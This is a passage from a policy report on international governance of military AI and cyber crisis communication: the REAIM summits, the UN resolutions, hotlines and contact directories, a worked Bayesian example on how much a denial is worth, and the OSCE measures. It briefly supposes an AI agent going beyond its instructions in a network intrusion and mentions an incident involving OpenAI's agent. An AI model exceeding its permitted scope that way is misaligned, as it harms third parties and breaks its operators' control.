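| Political Declaration | November 2023 | 58 states by late 2024 | Led it; has suspended work | Not endorsed | Not endorsed |
| Seoul Blueprint for Action | September 2024 | About 60 states | Endorsed | Attended, not endorsed | Not invited |
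| A Coruña principles | February 2026 | 35 of 85 states present | Opted out | Opted out | Not invited |
| Resolution 79/239 | 24 December 2024 | 159 for, 2 against, 5 abstaining | For | For | Against |
| Resolution 80/58 | 1 December 2025 | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining | Against | For | Against |

China has supported only the most general of the three summit texts, the call to action in The Hague. The Straits Times does not count China as a supporter of either the Hague or the Seoul text, which is correct only for Seoul.

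The REAIM organisers have not invited Russia since its invasion of Ukraine. Russia calls the process "destructive" and an attempt by a narrow group of countries to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else, according to Just Security. The complaint has some basis, because a summit that excludes a major military power cannot represent all states. But Russia also voted against both General Assembly resolutions, even though it has a seat there.

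States that endorsed the Political Declaration held their first plenary in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight, with the United States as the main organiser. Just Security reported in July 2026 that Washington had suspended its efforts, despite considerable interest among like-minded states. Governments that endorsed the declaration can still apply it at home, but they no longer have a lead government to call meetings, recruit new endorsers or check what endorsers have done.

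### Why support fell at A Coruña

About two-thirds of the governments at the Seoul summit endorsed its blueprint, while about two-fifths of those at A Coruña endorsed that summit's text. The A Coruña signatories included Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The United States had endorsed the previous texts but opted out of this one. People at the summit gave The Straits Times three explanations, but these are the impressions of a few participants, and nobody has systematically asked the 50 states that did not sign.

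Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies even in a non-binding text. This is plausible, because a government can support "responsible use" without consulting its armed forces, but to endorse a principle on sharing oversight arrangements it must ask what those arrangements are and who may see them. Yet the Political Declaration was at least as specific and still gathered 58 endorsements. The United States backed it, which suggests that detail deters governments more when no powerful ally is asking them to accept it.

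Several delegates pointed to strain between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about that relationship made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Many of America's closest allies signed anyway, so the strain cannot have been decisive for them. It may have mattered more to states that depend on the United States for their defence and had put less effort into the REAIM process, since they lost little by staying out.

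Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", caught between introducing responsible limits and not wanting to restrict themselves in comparison with their adversaries. He said Russia and China were moving fast, which made it more urgent both to develop AI and to work on its responsible use.

The dilemma fits some of the principles better than others. Testing takes time, so a government that tests thoroughly may field a system months after a rival that does not. But training operators to recognise the software's mistakes makes a force more effective, so a state has reason to do it whatever its rivals do. The dilemma also applies only to governments that expect to keep their word, since a state that meant to ignore the principles would lose nothing by signing. If fear of unilateral restraint did keep governments from signing, they took the text more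 seriously than its voluntary status would suggest.

Two months before A Coruña, 167 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI, so the fall in endorsements did not come from a general loss of interest. Most of those states would support discussion of the subject but would not, or not yet, endorse 20 principles for their own armed forces.

The REAIM summit in The Hague commissioned an independent body, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, to write recommendations for governments and others. South Korea launched the commission's report, *Responsible by Design*, during a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The organisers had postponed the third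 summit from that month to February 2026, and the launch gave the process a published result in the meantime. The report's recommendations come from appointed experts, so no government has to accept or reject them.

Kenya announced in June 2026 that it would host a fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027, though some observers had expected the A Coruña summit to be the last. Just Security suggests that the organisers could use it to give governments in the global south better access to the companies and researchers who develop the technology. It also notes that the United States is less supportive of REAIM than before but has not rejected it the way it has rejected a UN role in governing AI.

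### The General Assembly's resolutions

The Netherlands and South Korea, which founded the REAIM process, also sponsor the UN General Assembly's resolutions on military AI. The first, resolution 79/239, passed on 24 December 2024, with only Russia and North Korea voting against it. Its opening paragraph affirms that international law "applies to matters governed by it" throughout the life cycle of military AI (*UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*, 2024).

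The phrase is carefully drafted, though it sounds circular. It rules out the claim that AI falls outside existing law, while leaving open how far the law governs stages such as design and training. The resolution has very wide backing but little detail. It confirms that the law on attacks applies to an AI-assisted attack, but does not help a military lawyer decide what precautions the attacker has to take.

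The resolution also asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect states' views on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons, which the CCW's parties were already discussing. Bruun and colleagues summarise his report, published in June 2025, which drew on 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states. A similar request on lethal autonomous weapons a year earlier drew submissions from 73 states. Bruun and colleagues take this to mean that governments have stronger capacity, or at least more developed positions, on autonomous weapons. States had debated those weapons in Geneva for a decade, but many had probably never needed an official view on software that helps a commander choose among options.

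States told the Secretary-General that military AI could improve speed and precision and make fewer errors than humans in tasks such as surveillance, logistics, cyber defence and peacekeeping. They also warned that it leaves less time for targeting decisions, weakens human control over force, widens the gap between advanced and other militaries, and raises the risk of miscalculation. Many said the dangers are greatest when AI supports decisions to use force. States often asked for rules that address how armed forces use AI rather than the technology itself, and that cover its whole life cycle, including procurement.

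The submissions produced eleven priorities for future talks, including agreed definitions, confidence-building measures, AI that directly supports combat, and compliance by private companies. The report also records a concern that REAIM and the Political Declaration, though useful, could fragment the field and undermine more inclusive efforts. Guterres urged nuclear-armed states to agree that only humans would decide on the use of nuclear weapons. He recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI and suggested that regional groups of states develop confidence-building measures suited to the technology.

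The second resolution, 80/58, which the Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025, took a small step in that direction. It urged states to pursue national, regional and global efforts on military AI, and it convened three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. UNODA was to support the meeting and write a factual summary for the First Committee. The Netherlands and South Korea had 66 co-sponsors.

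Burundi, Israel and the United States joined Russia and North Korea in voting against the second resolution. The number of states in favour rose from 159 to 167, but their share of those voting or abstaining fell from about 96 to about 94 per cent. The total voting or abstaining rose from 166 for the first resolution, which came to a vote on Christmas Eve, to 177 a year later. Sources differ on the earlier First Committee vote on the second resolution. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* counts 163 states in favour, while the Arms Control Association counts 166. Both count five against and five abstaining.

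### What the United States, Russia and China want

The United States voted for the 2024 resolution but voted no in 2025, when its delegation said the text risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The Arms Control Association links the no vote to President Trump's aim of winning a race for global dominance in AI and to the technology industry's claim that even mild international controls would hold American companies back.

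The American objection overstates what the resolution did, since three days of informal discussion cannot control anything. But the United States was concerned about where the talks would lead, and that concern had some basis, because the Secretary-General had asked for a dedicated process and most states at the Geneva exchanges wanted one. The United States has resisted such steps elsewhere. Earlier in 2026 it opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies in the UN Disarmament Commission, which could then meet only informally to discuss its working methods, according to Just Security. At the Security Council in September, the American representative rejected global governance of AI and any shifting of responsibility to international organisations, according to the Russian technology outlet CNews.

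Russia wants any talks on military AI to run on consensus and include all the big powers. At the Geneva exchanges, it said the Disarmament Commission should host them and could agree on practical guiding principles. Just Security calls this proposal perhaps mischievous, because the United States had just kept that commission from meeting formally. Russia also rejects legally binding rules for military AI, which its representative in Geneva adamantly opposed, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026).

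In the UN cyber talks, by contrast, Russia presses for binding rules. It also supports some UN texts on civilian AI. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee voted 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, to adopt a Russian draft on access to AI and the dangers of monopoly. The draft expressly excludes military uses. Russia's preference between voluntary and binding rules therefore seems to depend on whether a subject affects its own forces, much as it does for other powers.

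China voted for both military AI resolutions and attended the Geneva exchanges. It publicly favours a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but abstained on the Assembly's 2025 resolution about them. In Geneva, it accused the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies. At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for limits and close cooperation, and accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony".

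China has been much more willing to support a UN process than to endorse principles for its own armed forces. Its UN votes do not require it to disclose or change anything, and they let it contrast itself with the United States. It also has reason to prefer the UN to the REAIM summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea set up and run with partners. Its record so far does not show which motive matters more.

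### The Geneva exchanges and the autumn vote

The informal exchanges took place on 15–17 June 2026 without the United States. Governments and academic experts briefed participants on systems already in use. Klare cites decision-support tools that recommend courses of action to commanders, and the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces identify targets during the US-Israeli air strikes on Iran between February and April 2026. Many participants said that such systems speed up combat decisions, leave less time for informed judgement and make errors more likely to cause civilian deaths or unintended escalation. Some also warned about AI in nuclear command systems.

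Participants considered responses ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to non-binding measures, including exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They did not agree on any of these, but largely agreed that further consultations would be useful. The South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states use the following months to consider what the Assembly should do next.

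Most states wanted a universal process at the UN, and many saw an open-ended working group (OEWG), like those used for the cyber talks, as the obvious form. Just Security reports that several states wanted such a group to focus on particular subjects, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. This would avoid the long general debates that slowed the cyber groups.

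Timing complicated the decision, because the First Committee would meet in October but the CCW's parties would not decide the future of their own autonomous weapons talks until November. A new group might duplicate or weaken those talks, while waiting could cause a year's delay. Small delegations were also tired, since the UN had recently run working groups on cyber security, outer space and biological weapons. The absence of the United States was a separate problem. Just Security argues that a process counts as universal if every state can join, whether or not all of them do. That is a reasonable test of procedure, but a country that stays outside is unlikely to change its conduct to match the result.

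The First Committee adopted the third Dutch and South Korean resolution on 30 October 2026, with 171 states in favour. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), an article on the South Korean government's website, reports that the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. The phrase suggests a process more regular than the June exchanges but less formal than an OEWG. This looks like a compromise for sponsors who did not want to wait for the CCW or compete with it.

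The CCW talks now run to 2028, so until then states will discuss military AI in two UN processes, one on autonomous weapons and one on other military uses of AI. This division is awkward in practice because the same target-recognition software can advise an officer in one setting and guide a weapon without an officer in another.

The principles that states have endorsed address governments, which often buy military AI systems from companies. UNIDIR has begun work that also covers the companies. It launched a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in June, and in October it planned a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the institute is also preparing voluntary guidelines for defence and software companies, after consulting developers, subcontractors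 and investors. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, argues that companies' decisions in design and development determine whether a military system is reliable and can operate within the law.

Geiss was vague about what the forum would do, but he said that all five major nuclear powers had helped fund the centre, including the United States and Russia, which both voted against the 2025 resolution. The two countries may find it easier to support research and discussion at an institute that cannot adopt rules than to join a process run by member states.

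## Contact points, hotlines and crisis channels

A crisis channel lets one government ask another what has just happened. It may be a secure line between two leaders' offices, a message link between two defence ministries, or a list of names and email addresses that an international organisation keeps. Crisis channels are for events that nobody announced, whereas the Helsinki measures had states give notice of exercises in advance.

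### From incident to judgement

Suppose engineers at an electricity company find an intruder in their network. They tell their national computer emergency response team, which traces the connection to servers in a neighbouring country. The team cannot tell whether the neighbour's armed forces sent the intruder, whether criminals rented the servers, or whether an AI agent went beyond its instructions. An official looks up the neighbour's designated contact, sends the time of the intrusion and the network addresses, and asks about it. The contact acknowledges the message and asks the agencies that might know. The neighbour may deny involvement, admit an error or offer evidence. The victim's government then revises its view of what happened and decides how to respond.

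Using a hotline to resolve a cyber intrusion can fail at any step. The hacked company may not notice the intruder for months. The official listed as the contact may have changed jobs, or may lack the authority to get an answer from an intelligence service at night. The intelligence service may mislead its own foreign ministry. Test messages and exercises can show whether a contact answers, but whether the victim believes the answer depends on what it contains.

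### What a denial is worth

The percentages in this example are assumed for illustration. A government thinks an intrusion is 30% likely to be deliberate and 70% likely to be an accident. It asks the other state, which denies any intent. The government estimates that a state would send such a denial in 60% of deliberate cases and 90% of accidents. Out of 100 similar intrusions, it would expect denials in 18 of the 30 deliberate cases and 63 of the 70 accidents. Since 18 of those 81 denials would be false, the government should lower its estimate that the intrusion was deliberate from 30% to about 22%.

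Now suppose the other state sends its logs, the records a computer keeps of connections and commands, and the victim's engineers can check them against their own. The logs would look innocent in 90% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate cases, because convincing forgeries are hard to make. Out of 30 deliberate cases and 70 accidents, 3 deliberate cases and 63 accidents would produce innocent-looking logs. If the logs look innocent, the chance of a deliberate act therefore falls to about 5%.

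| What the victim receives | Chance if deliberate | Chance if accidental | Revised chance that it was deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare denial | 60% | 90% | 22% |
| No denial | 40% | 10% | 63% |
| Logs that look innocent | 10% | 90% | 5% |
| Logs that look incriminating | 90% | 10% | 79% |

A bare denial does little to change another government's estimate of the chance that an incident was deliberate, because a guilty government can send one almost as easily as an innocent one. Logs change the estimate much more because a guilty government would struggle to produce logs that support its denial. States therefore gain more from a channel if they agree beforehand what evidence they will send through it. Even a small change can matter, however, since a government that would retaliate only if it put the chance of a deliberate act above 25% would hold back if a bare denial lowered its estimate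 to 25% or less.

The second row shows why current contact details matter. If the victim knows that its message arrived, the lack of a denial raises its estimate from 30% to 63%. If half of all such messages never reach anyone, the same silence raises it only to about 35%, because the message may have gone to an old email address. A reliable channel thus makes silence more informative, but also makes an innocent government that is slow to reply look guilty.

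Governments may also withhold logs for reasons unrelated to guilt. Logs can reveal how a state monitors its networks or how a military system's software selects targets. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024), two of whose four writers worked at OpenAI, proposes that states share the results of tests on their AI models, including known flaws, before a crisis. If a state had already disclosed the flaw that caused an incident, its claim of a malfunction would be more credible.

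Disclosing a system's flaws in advance would make it harder for a state to invent a false excuse after an incident, although a state could disclose a flaw to have an excuse ready. A rival could also exploit the flaw. States are therefore more likely to disclose faults they have already fixed, or general limits such as poor performance in fog, than weaknesses in systems in service.

### The UN directory of contacts

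The widest network is the Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory, which UNODA runs. Dominioni (2026), in *Confidence-building measures*, traces it to a mention of national contacts in the 2013 expert report. The working group agreed to create the directory in 2022, and UNODA invited nominations on 8 January 2024. When the directory launched on 9 May, 92 states had named contacts. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) puts the number at 116 in February 2025. In October 2025 the working group's chair, Burhan Gafoor, told the First Committee that around 120 states had joined, a little over three-fifths of UN members, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 18th plenary meeting* (2025).

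States can list diplomatic and technical contacts in a global directory. Diplomats can ask whether a government ordered an operation, and technicians can pass on addresses and samples of malicious code. UNIDIR's *Global intergovernmental points of contact directory* describes the directory's aim as secure and direct communication about incidents, including those that affect critical infrastructure.

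UNODA checks the list with "ping" tests, emailing the contacts and asking them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. UNIDIR (2023) had recommended regular requests for updates, because contact details go out of date. The first test took place in June 2024. In March 2025 UNODA, UNIDIR and the UN's International Telecommunication Union ran the first simulation exercise. The working group's final report calls for the tests and exercises to continue regularly.

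The main public accounts of the tests do not give response rates. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states* reports that most states had appointed contacts and taken part in the first test, but fewer than half of UN members had named anyone a month before it. "Most" may refer only to the states in the directory. Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024) shows that the planned date, 10 June, was public a month ahead. A reply within a day to an expected email shows that someone reads the inbox, but it is little evidence that this person could get a useful answer from a military command during a fast-moving incident.

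States have not agreed on a standard form for messages. UNODA circulated a sample in March 2025, and the question now falls to the Global Mechanism. A common form could have fields for the evidence in the example above, including times, addresses and the logs each side is willing to share. Some governments want to limit what the directory is used for. According to Dominioni, states raised concerns about adding a platform for real-time information or a way to settle disputes, and some objected to using the directory to pass political judgement on other states' conduct.

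Proposals for dedicated private-sector contacts also met with caution, including from China and the United States. But companies often hold the best evidence, as in the case of OpenAI's agent and the Australian health portal.

No state is publicly documented as having used the directory to defuse a serious crisis. This is weak evidence that no state has done so, because governments rarely publish such messages, and an exchange that prevented a dispute would attract little attention.

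### Regional networks

Regional organisations had contact lists before the UN did, and their members used those lists as models for the UN's. Dominioni counted 81 mentions of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in the working group's sessions on confidence-building, 72 of ASEAN and 65 of the Organization of American States (OAS).

Under measures agreed in 2013, each of the OSCE's 57 participating states names a contact for ICT security, updates the details every year and reports any change within 30 days. The secretariat runs communication checks similar to the UN's. The participating states include the United States, Russia and Ukraine, so the network connects governments that have reason to fear one another's cyber operations.

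Southeast Asia has two overlapping arrangements. ASEAN's members link their national response teams and have held a joint drill every year since 2006. The ASEAN Regional Forum, a wider security body that also includes the United States, China, Russia and North Korea, has its own directory of contacts. In the Americas, OAS members name policy contacts through the organisation's counter-terrorism committee, and their response teams share warnings through a separate technical network. These arrangements are mainly useful against crime, since few governments in the region expect a cyberattack from a neighbour's armed forces.

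Contacts of this kind did not prevent the most prominent cyberattack of the war in Ukraine. In February 2022, as Russian troops invaded, an attack on the satellite company Viasat cut off thousands of users in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The United States and the European Union attributed it to Russia. Russia and Ukraine both belonged to the OSCE, but their contacts had no misunderstanding to clear up. Such channels can help with accidents and false alarms, and they can carry warnings, but they do little for the victim of a deliberate attack.

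### The US-Russia links of 2013

In June 2013 Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three cyber communication channels. Their countries' response teams would exchange technical information about malicious code. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which had exchanged arms-control notices around the clock since the 1980s, would also carry messages about cyber incidents. A direct voice line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council. The arrangement included both kinds of contact that the UN directory later adopted, as well as senior officials who could speak for their presidents.

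The best-documented use came on 31 October 2016, a week before the American presidential election. According to press reports, the Obama administration used the link between the centers to warn Moscow about interfering in the election and to say that international law applied to conduct in cyberspace. The Russian reply was reportedly non-committal. American officials saw no interference with vote counting on election day, but nobody can tell whether the message contributed to that. Hackers had already stolen and leaked emails from the Democratic Party before the message was sent.

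The message reached the right people, but its purpose was deterrence. Washington had publicly accused Russia more than three weeks earlier, so it was not asking whether the operation was an accident. A denial would have changed very little because, as in the example, a government that is already almost certain needs strong evidence to change its mind.

A Russian official said in April 2022 that Washington had closed the cybersecurity talks the two countries had begun in 2021. But Shoker and colleagues noted in March 2024 that Russia had kept sending notices of missile launches through the older risk reduction centers during its war in Ukraine. Those notices are routine, have a fixed content and benefit both sides every time. Officials have no such routine for a channel they use only in a crisis, and sending each message through it is a political decision.

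### The US-China talks and the AI channel

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start talks between their governments on AI. The two sides met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. US officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to US restrictions on China's technology industry. The meeting produced no joint statement or channel, and no second round followed. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports.

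The talks resumed under President Trump in a different setting. The Chinese commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place in September 2026 as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in Taiwan's United Daily News. During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the leaders agreed on a continuing dialogue and a channel for incidents.

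*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report on the website ChinaTechNews, quotes almost identical accounts from the two governments. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text kept "AI". The difference looks political, since the Trump administration uses "SI" to mean AI in general. It could still cause confusion if an official had to decide whether a fault in a simple image classifier counted as an "SI incident".

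Neither account defines an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether an incident could be a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and "who sits at each end". It also quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who called a hotline "a step in the right direction" but asked how either government could assure the other that an AI agent's intrusion into sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack.

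On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He said either side could send a prompt warning about its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). According to the same article, public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

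A government's warning about its own system can be better evidence of an accident than a denial, because a government planning a covert intrusion has little reason to announce it before the victim notices. The same warning is much weaker evidence after the victim has discovered the intrusion. The channel's value will therefore depend heavily on how quickly companies tell their governments when a model goes wrong, and on whether governments pass the news on before they finish investigating.

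It also matters which officials are connected. Treasury and trade officials have led the AI dialogue, and they are unlikely to know what a military unit's systems were doing at a given time. The armed forces have separate contacts. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials held a crisis communications meeting in Washington on 2–3 November. A working group on unsafe encounters at sea met in Shanghai on 18–20 November. The two militaries were also finalising a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress was slow because American officials disagreed among themselves. Unless the governments decide in advance which line to use, both groups of officials could fail to handle an incident involving a military AI system.

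China also declined a secure call between defence ministers in February 2023, which the Pentagon had requested after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Refusing a call can be a way to protest, so channels are least dependable when relations are worst. Technical contacts may be less affected, since a call between engineers has less symbolic value than one between ministers.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. In China's account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should guard against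 AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Because the understanding was oral and only the US side has described it, an official using a hotline to ask whether a system had violated it would have no agreed text to cite.

The dialogue's next working session was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News. In the Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Abiri (2026) was still discussing on 24 November what the agenda should include, and proposed covering the steps developers must take before releasing a system. By early December there was no clear public confirmation that the session had taken place. The presidents spoke in Shenzhen within the deadline, but a conversation between leaders does not settle who answers the line or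 what information an alert should contain.

### Whether a universal directory connects the right states

RUSI objects that most of the states exchanging information are not potential enemies, and this applies to the UN directory. RUSI extends the objection to all but one of the regional agreements, which is arguably too harsh on the ASEAN Regional Forum's directory. It estimates that perhaps fifty countries have offensive cyber capabilities, and argues that the UN measures give these states no way to deal with one another directly. On this view, the UN directory is largely symbolic.

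The objection is convincing for war between major powers. Two governments that fear each other need a hotline staffed at all hours, officials who can speak for military commands, and some agreement on evidence. A directory of email addresses for 120 states provides none of these.

A state hit by a cyberattack often needs to reach a state that is not its rival. An intruder may route an attack through rented servers in several countries, and the quickest way to stop it may be to ask one of those countries to preserve logs or disconnect a machine. Norm (c), on the use of a state's territory, depends on the victim being able to find someone to notify. The United States or China may already know whom to call in most capitals, but a small government with few embassies and no large intelligence service may not.

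Costa Rica needed this kind of help in 2022, before the directory existed. Criminals used ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays, to disable systems at the finance ministry and other public bodies, and the government had to seek help abroad. In the working group, delegations including El Salvador, South Africa and Laos stressed that states need training and resources to take part in the directory, which makes sense if they see the directory mainly as a way to get help.

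A directory can also support a channel between rivals. If one government suspects another of an intrusion that passed through a third country, the third country's logs may be more believable than anything the suspect sends, because it has less reason to forge them.

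## Information exchange, notification and declared limits

Governments can also reduce the risk of misreading one another before anything goes wrong by sharing how they organise their forces and what threats they see, giving notice of planned actions, or declaring that they will not do certain things. On cyber issues, they have exchanged a good deal of information but have agreed to almost no prior notice or limits. On military AI, they have adopted little beyond general principles and a few statements about nuclear weapons.

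### The OSCE and UN lists

OSCE states agreed on eleven cyber confidence-building measures in 2013 and five more in 2016. UN members agreed on four global measures in 2023 and another four in 2024. Many of the global measures resemble the OSCE's. The table sorts both lists by the action each measure calls for. The uptake ratings come from Pleil's *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (2025). Pleil interviewed experts and looked for evidence of what states actually do.

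| Action | OSCE measures (with their numbers) | UN measures | Uptake of the OSCE measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share views on threats | National views on threats (1) | None specific to threats | Limited |
| Share policy and doctrine | Steps for an open and secure internet (4); strategies and organisation (7); national terminology (9) | Share strategies, policies and laws | Wide for 7 and 9, limited for 4 |
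| Talk and consult | Consult to reduce misperception (3); use the OSCE as a forum (5); name contacts (8); use its secure network (10); meet three times a year (11); practise protected communication (13) | Name contacts; hold dialogues and consultations | Wide for all six |
| Protect infrastructure and repair flaws | Work with companies (14); cooperate on critical infrastructure (15); report vulnerabilities (16) | Exchange practice on critical infrastructure; work with companies | Wide for 14 and 15, limited for 16 |
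| Cooperate and train | Cooperation between national agencies (2); laws against criminal use (6); workshops (12) | Practise the measures together; exchange information on capacity-building; hold seminars and training | Wide for 6, limited for 12, too little data on 2 |

No measure on either list requires a state to announce an operation, admit observers or limit what its cyber forces do. Russia helped draft the 2016 additions, and its Foreign Ministry singled out their voluntary nature as a main element of Russia's approach. In 2017 the OSCE states decided to add no more measures for the time being and to work on the existing ones.

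The OSCE reports that the share of its states applying at least one of the sixteen measures rose from 61% in 2015 to 98% in 2022. But 56 of the 57 states, also 98%, have named a contact, and that simple step alone could account for the whole 2022 figure.

Pleil's ratings are more informative, though her standard for "widely implemented" is generous. She puts eleven of the sixteen measures in that category, including consultation (3), which no state has used in a real incident. She bases that rating on agreed procedures and on exercises in 2024 and 2025. She rates the measure on cybercrime laws (6) highly partly because 85% of OSCE states have signed or ratified the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which they did to catch criminals. On critical infrastructure (15), 35 of the 57 states have a scale for classifying the severity of incidents or are developing one, but EU law had already led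 nearly all EU members to adopt one. Pleil acknowledges this and calls it implicit implementation. As with Pawlak's study of the EU, it is hard to tell which laws states would have passed without the measures.

Two of the four measures with limited uptake cover threat assessments and software vulnerabilities, information that intelligence services often prefer to keep to themselves. States have been more willing to share strategies that they publish anyway. By 2019 they had put more than 200 documents on the OSCE's internal platform, though its use has since declined somewhat. Serbia has compiled a public glossary of over 2,000 national cyber terms, but the states have stopped trying to agree on common definitions because the terms themselves are politically disputed.

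The most practical result may be the nine standard forms that OSCE states can use to report an incident, ask for information, express concern or request consultations. States can send them over a secure network that the organisation already ran for military notices. In 2025, the UN Secretariat produced an optional template for states to use with the UN's contact directory.

### Why prior notice and numerical ceilings fit software badly

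The Helsinki measures relied on prior notice and on troops that other governments could count. Prior notice works poorly for cyber operations because announcing an intrusion defeats its purpose.

Cyberweapons are also hard to count. Pleil explains that a state can copy malware without limit and send it around the world in seconds, and that governments have no agreed definition of a cyberweapon. Defenders use the same scanning and testing tools as attackers. Some intruders barely use malware. In a technique called "living off the land", which Chinese groups increasingly use, an intruder works with the administrative programs already installed on the victim's machines, so an inspector could search the attacker's computers without finding anything to count. Inspectors would also need deep access to government networks, which could expose the weaknesses of the state that let them in. States do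 accept intrusive nuclear inspections, as Pleil points out, but nuclear material is physical and inspectors can measure it.

Inspectors could count a military's uncrewed boats or aircraft, but they could not see from the outside which ones can choose targets without an operator. Two drones that look identical might run different software, and an update could quickly give the more limited one the same functions. A ceiling of 200 autonomous drones would therefore do little to constrain a state that had 2,000 remotely piloted drones it could convert.

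Several substitutes avoid these problems, including notice after the event. Since May 2022 Germany has been telling its OSCE partners about major incidents on its own networks, including a 2023 attack on Südwestfalen-IT, a company that runs computer systems for local councils. Such reports cause the victim some embarrassment, but they let other governments check whether the same intruder has reached them. States could also give prior notice of cyber activity that is not secret, such as large exercises that a neighbour might mistake for an attack.

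Data on people and organisations could partly replace counts of weapons. Pleil suggests that the kinds of experts a state recruits, the military cyber units it sets up and its spending on contracts with offensive cyber companies could together reveal trends, though none would be enough alone. States could also limit effects rather than tools, as the UN norm on critical infrastructure does. Observers can see that a power station has stopped working without counting malware, although the victim still has to establish who was responsible.

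### Proposals for military AI

The 2021 CNAS report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre contains the fullest early list of measures for military AI. They present the measures as ideas for study and discuss the drawbacks of each. The table condenses their list and adds what states are publicly known to have done by the end of 2026.

| Proposal | Main drawback | What states have done since |
|---|---|---|
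| Code of conduct or statement of principles | Disagreement over details could split states into rival forums | The Political Declaration and the REAIM texts |
| Talks between armed forces about AI | Hardest to hold when trust is lowest | No regular talks between rivals devoted to military AI |
| Publish testing processes; agree common testing standards | Could help an adversary to field more reliable systems | Some states publish general rules; rivals do not exchange procedures |
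| Joint civilian research on AI safety | Results could also help an adversary's armed forces | A network of national AI safety institutes, launched in 2024 without China or Russia |
| Agreement on autonomous incidents | A state may gain by breaking the rules | None |
| Marking of autonomous platforms | Deception; "levels of autonomy" are hard to define | None agreed |
| Areas closed to autonomous systems | May look like giving up a territorial claim | None agreed |
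| Human control over nuclear launch | Gives up automatic retaliation | Statements in 2022 and 2024 |
| No uncrewed platforms for launching nuclear weapons | Some states may want them to guarantee retaliation | None |

The measures states have adopted mostly leave their ships, aircraft and vehicles free to operate as before. States have not adopted the proposals for contested areas, where an accident was thought most likely to lead to a clash.

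Horowitz and Scharre saw a drawback in exchanging testing practice. A navy that learns from another how to test its target-recognition software will make fewer mistakes in peacetime but will also fight better in a war. They suggest sharing the outline of the testing process and withholding the technical methods, much as the United States encourages other states to review the legality of new weapons but does not publish its own reviews. An outline shows that an armed force has a testing system, but it gives little evidence of whether a particular weapon passed.

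UNIDIR has since studied what confidence-building measures for AI would need to address. Its research separates faults in the technology, including poor safety, weak security and badly designed interaction with operators, from wider dangers such as miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons. These call for different measures because testing can reduce faults, but a system that works perfectly can still alarm a neighbouring state. Participants in the informal UN exchanges of June 2026 discussed measures of this kind but adopted none.

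### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

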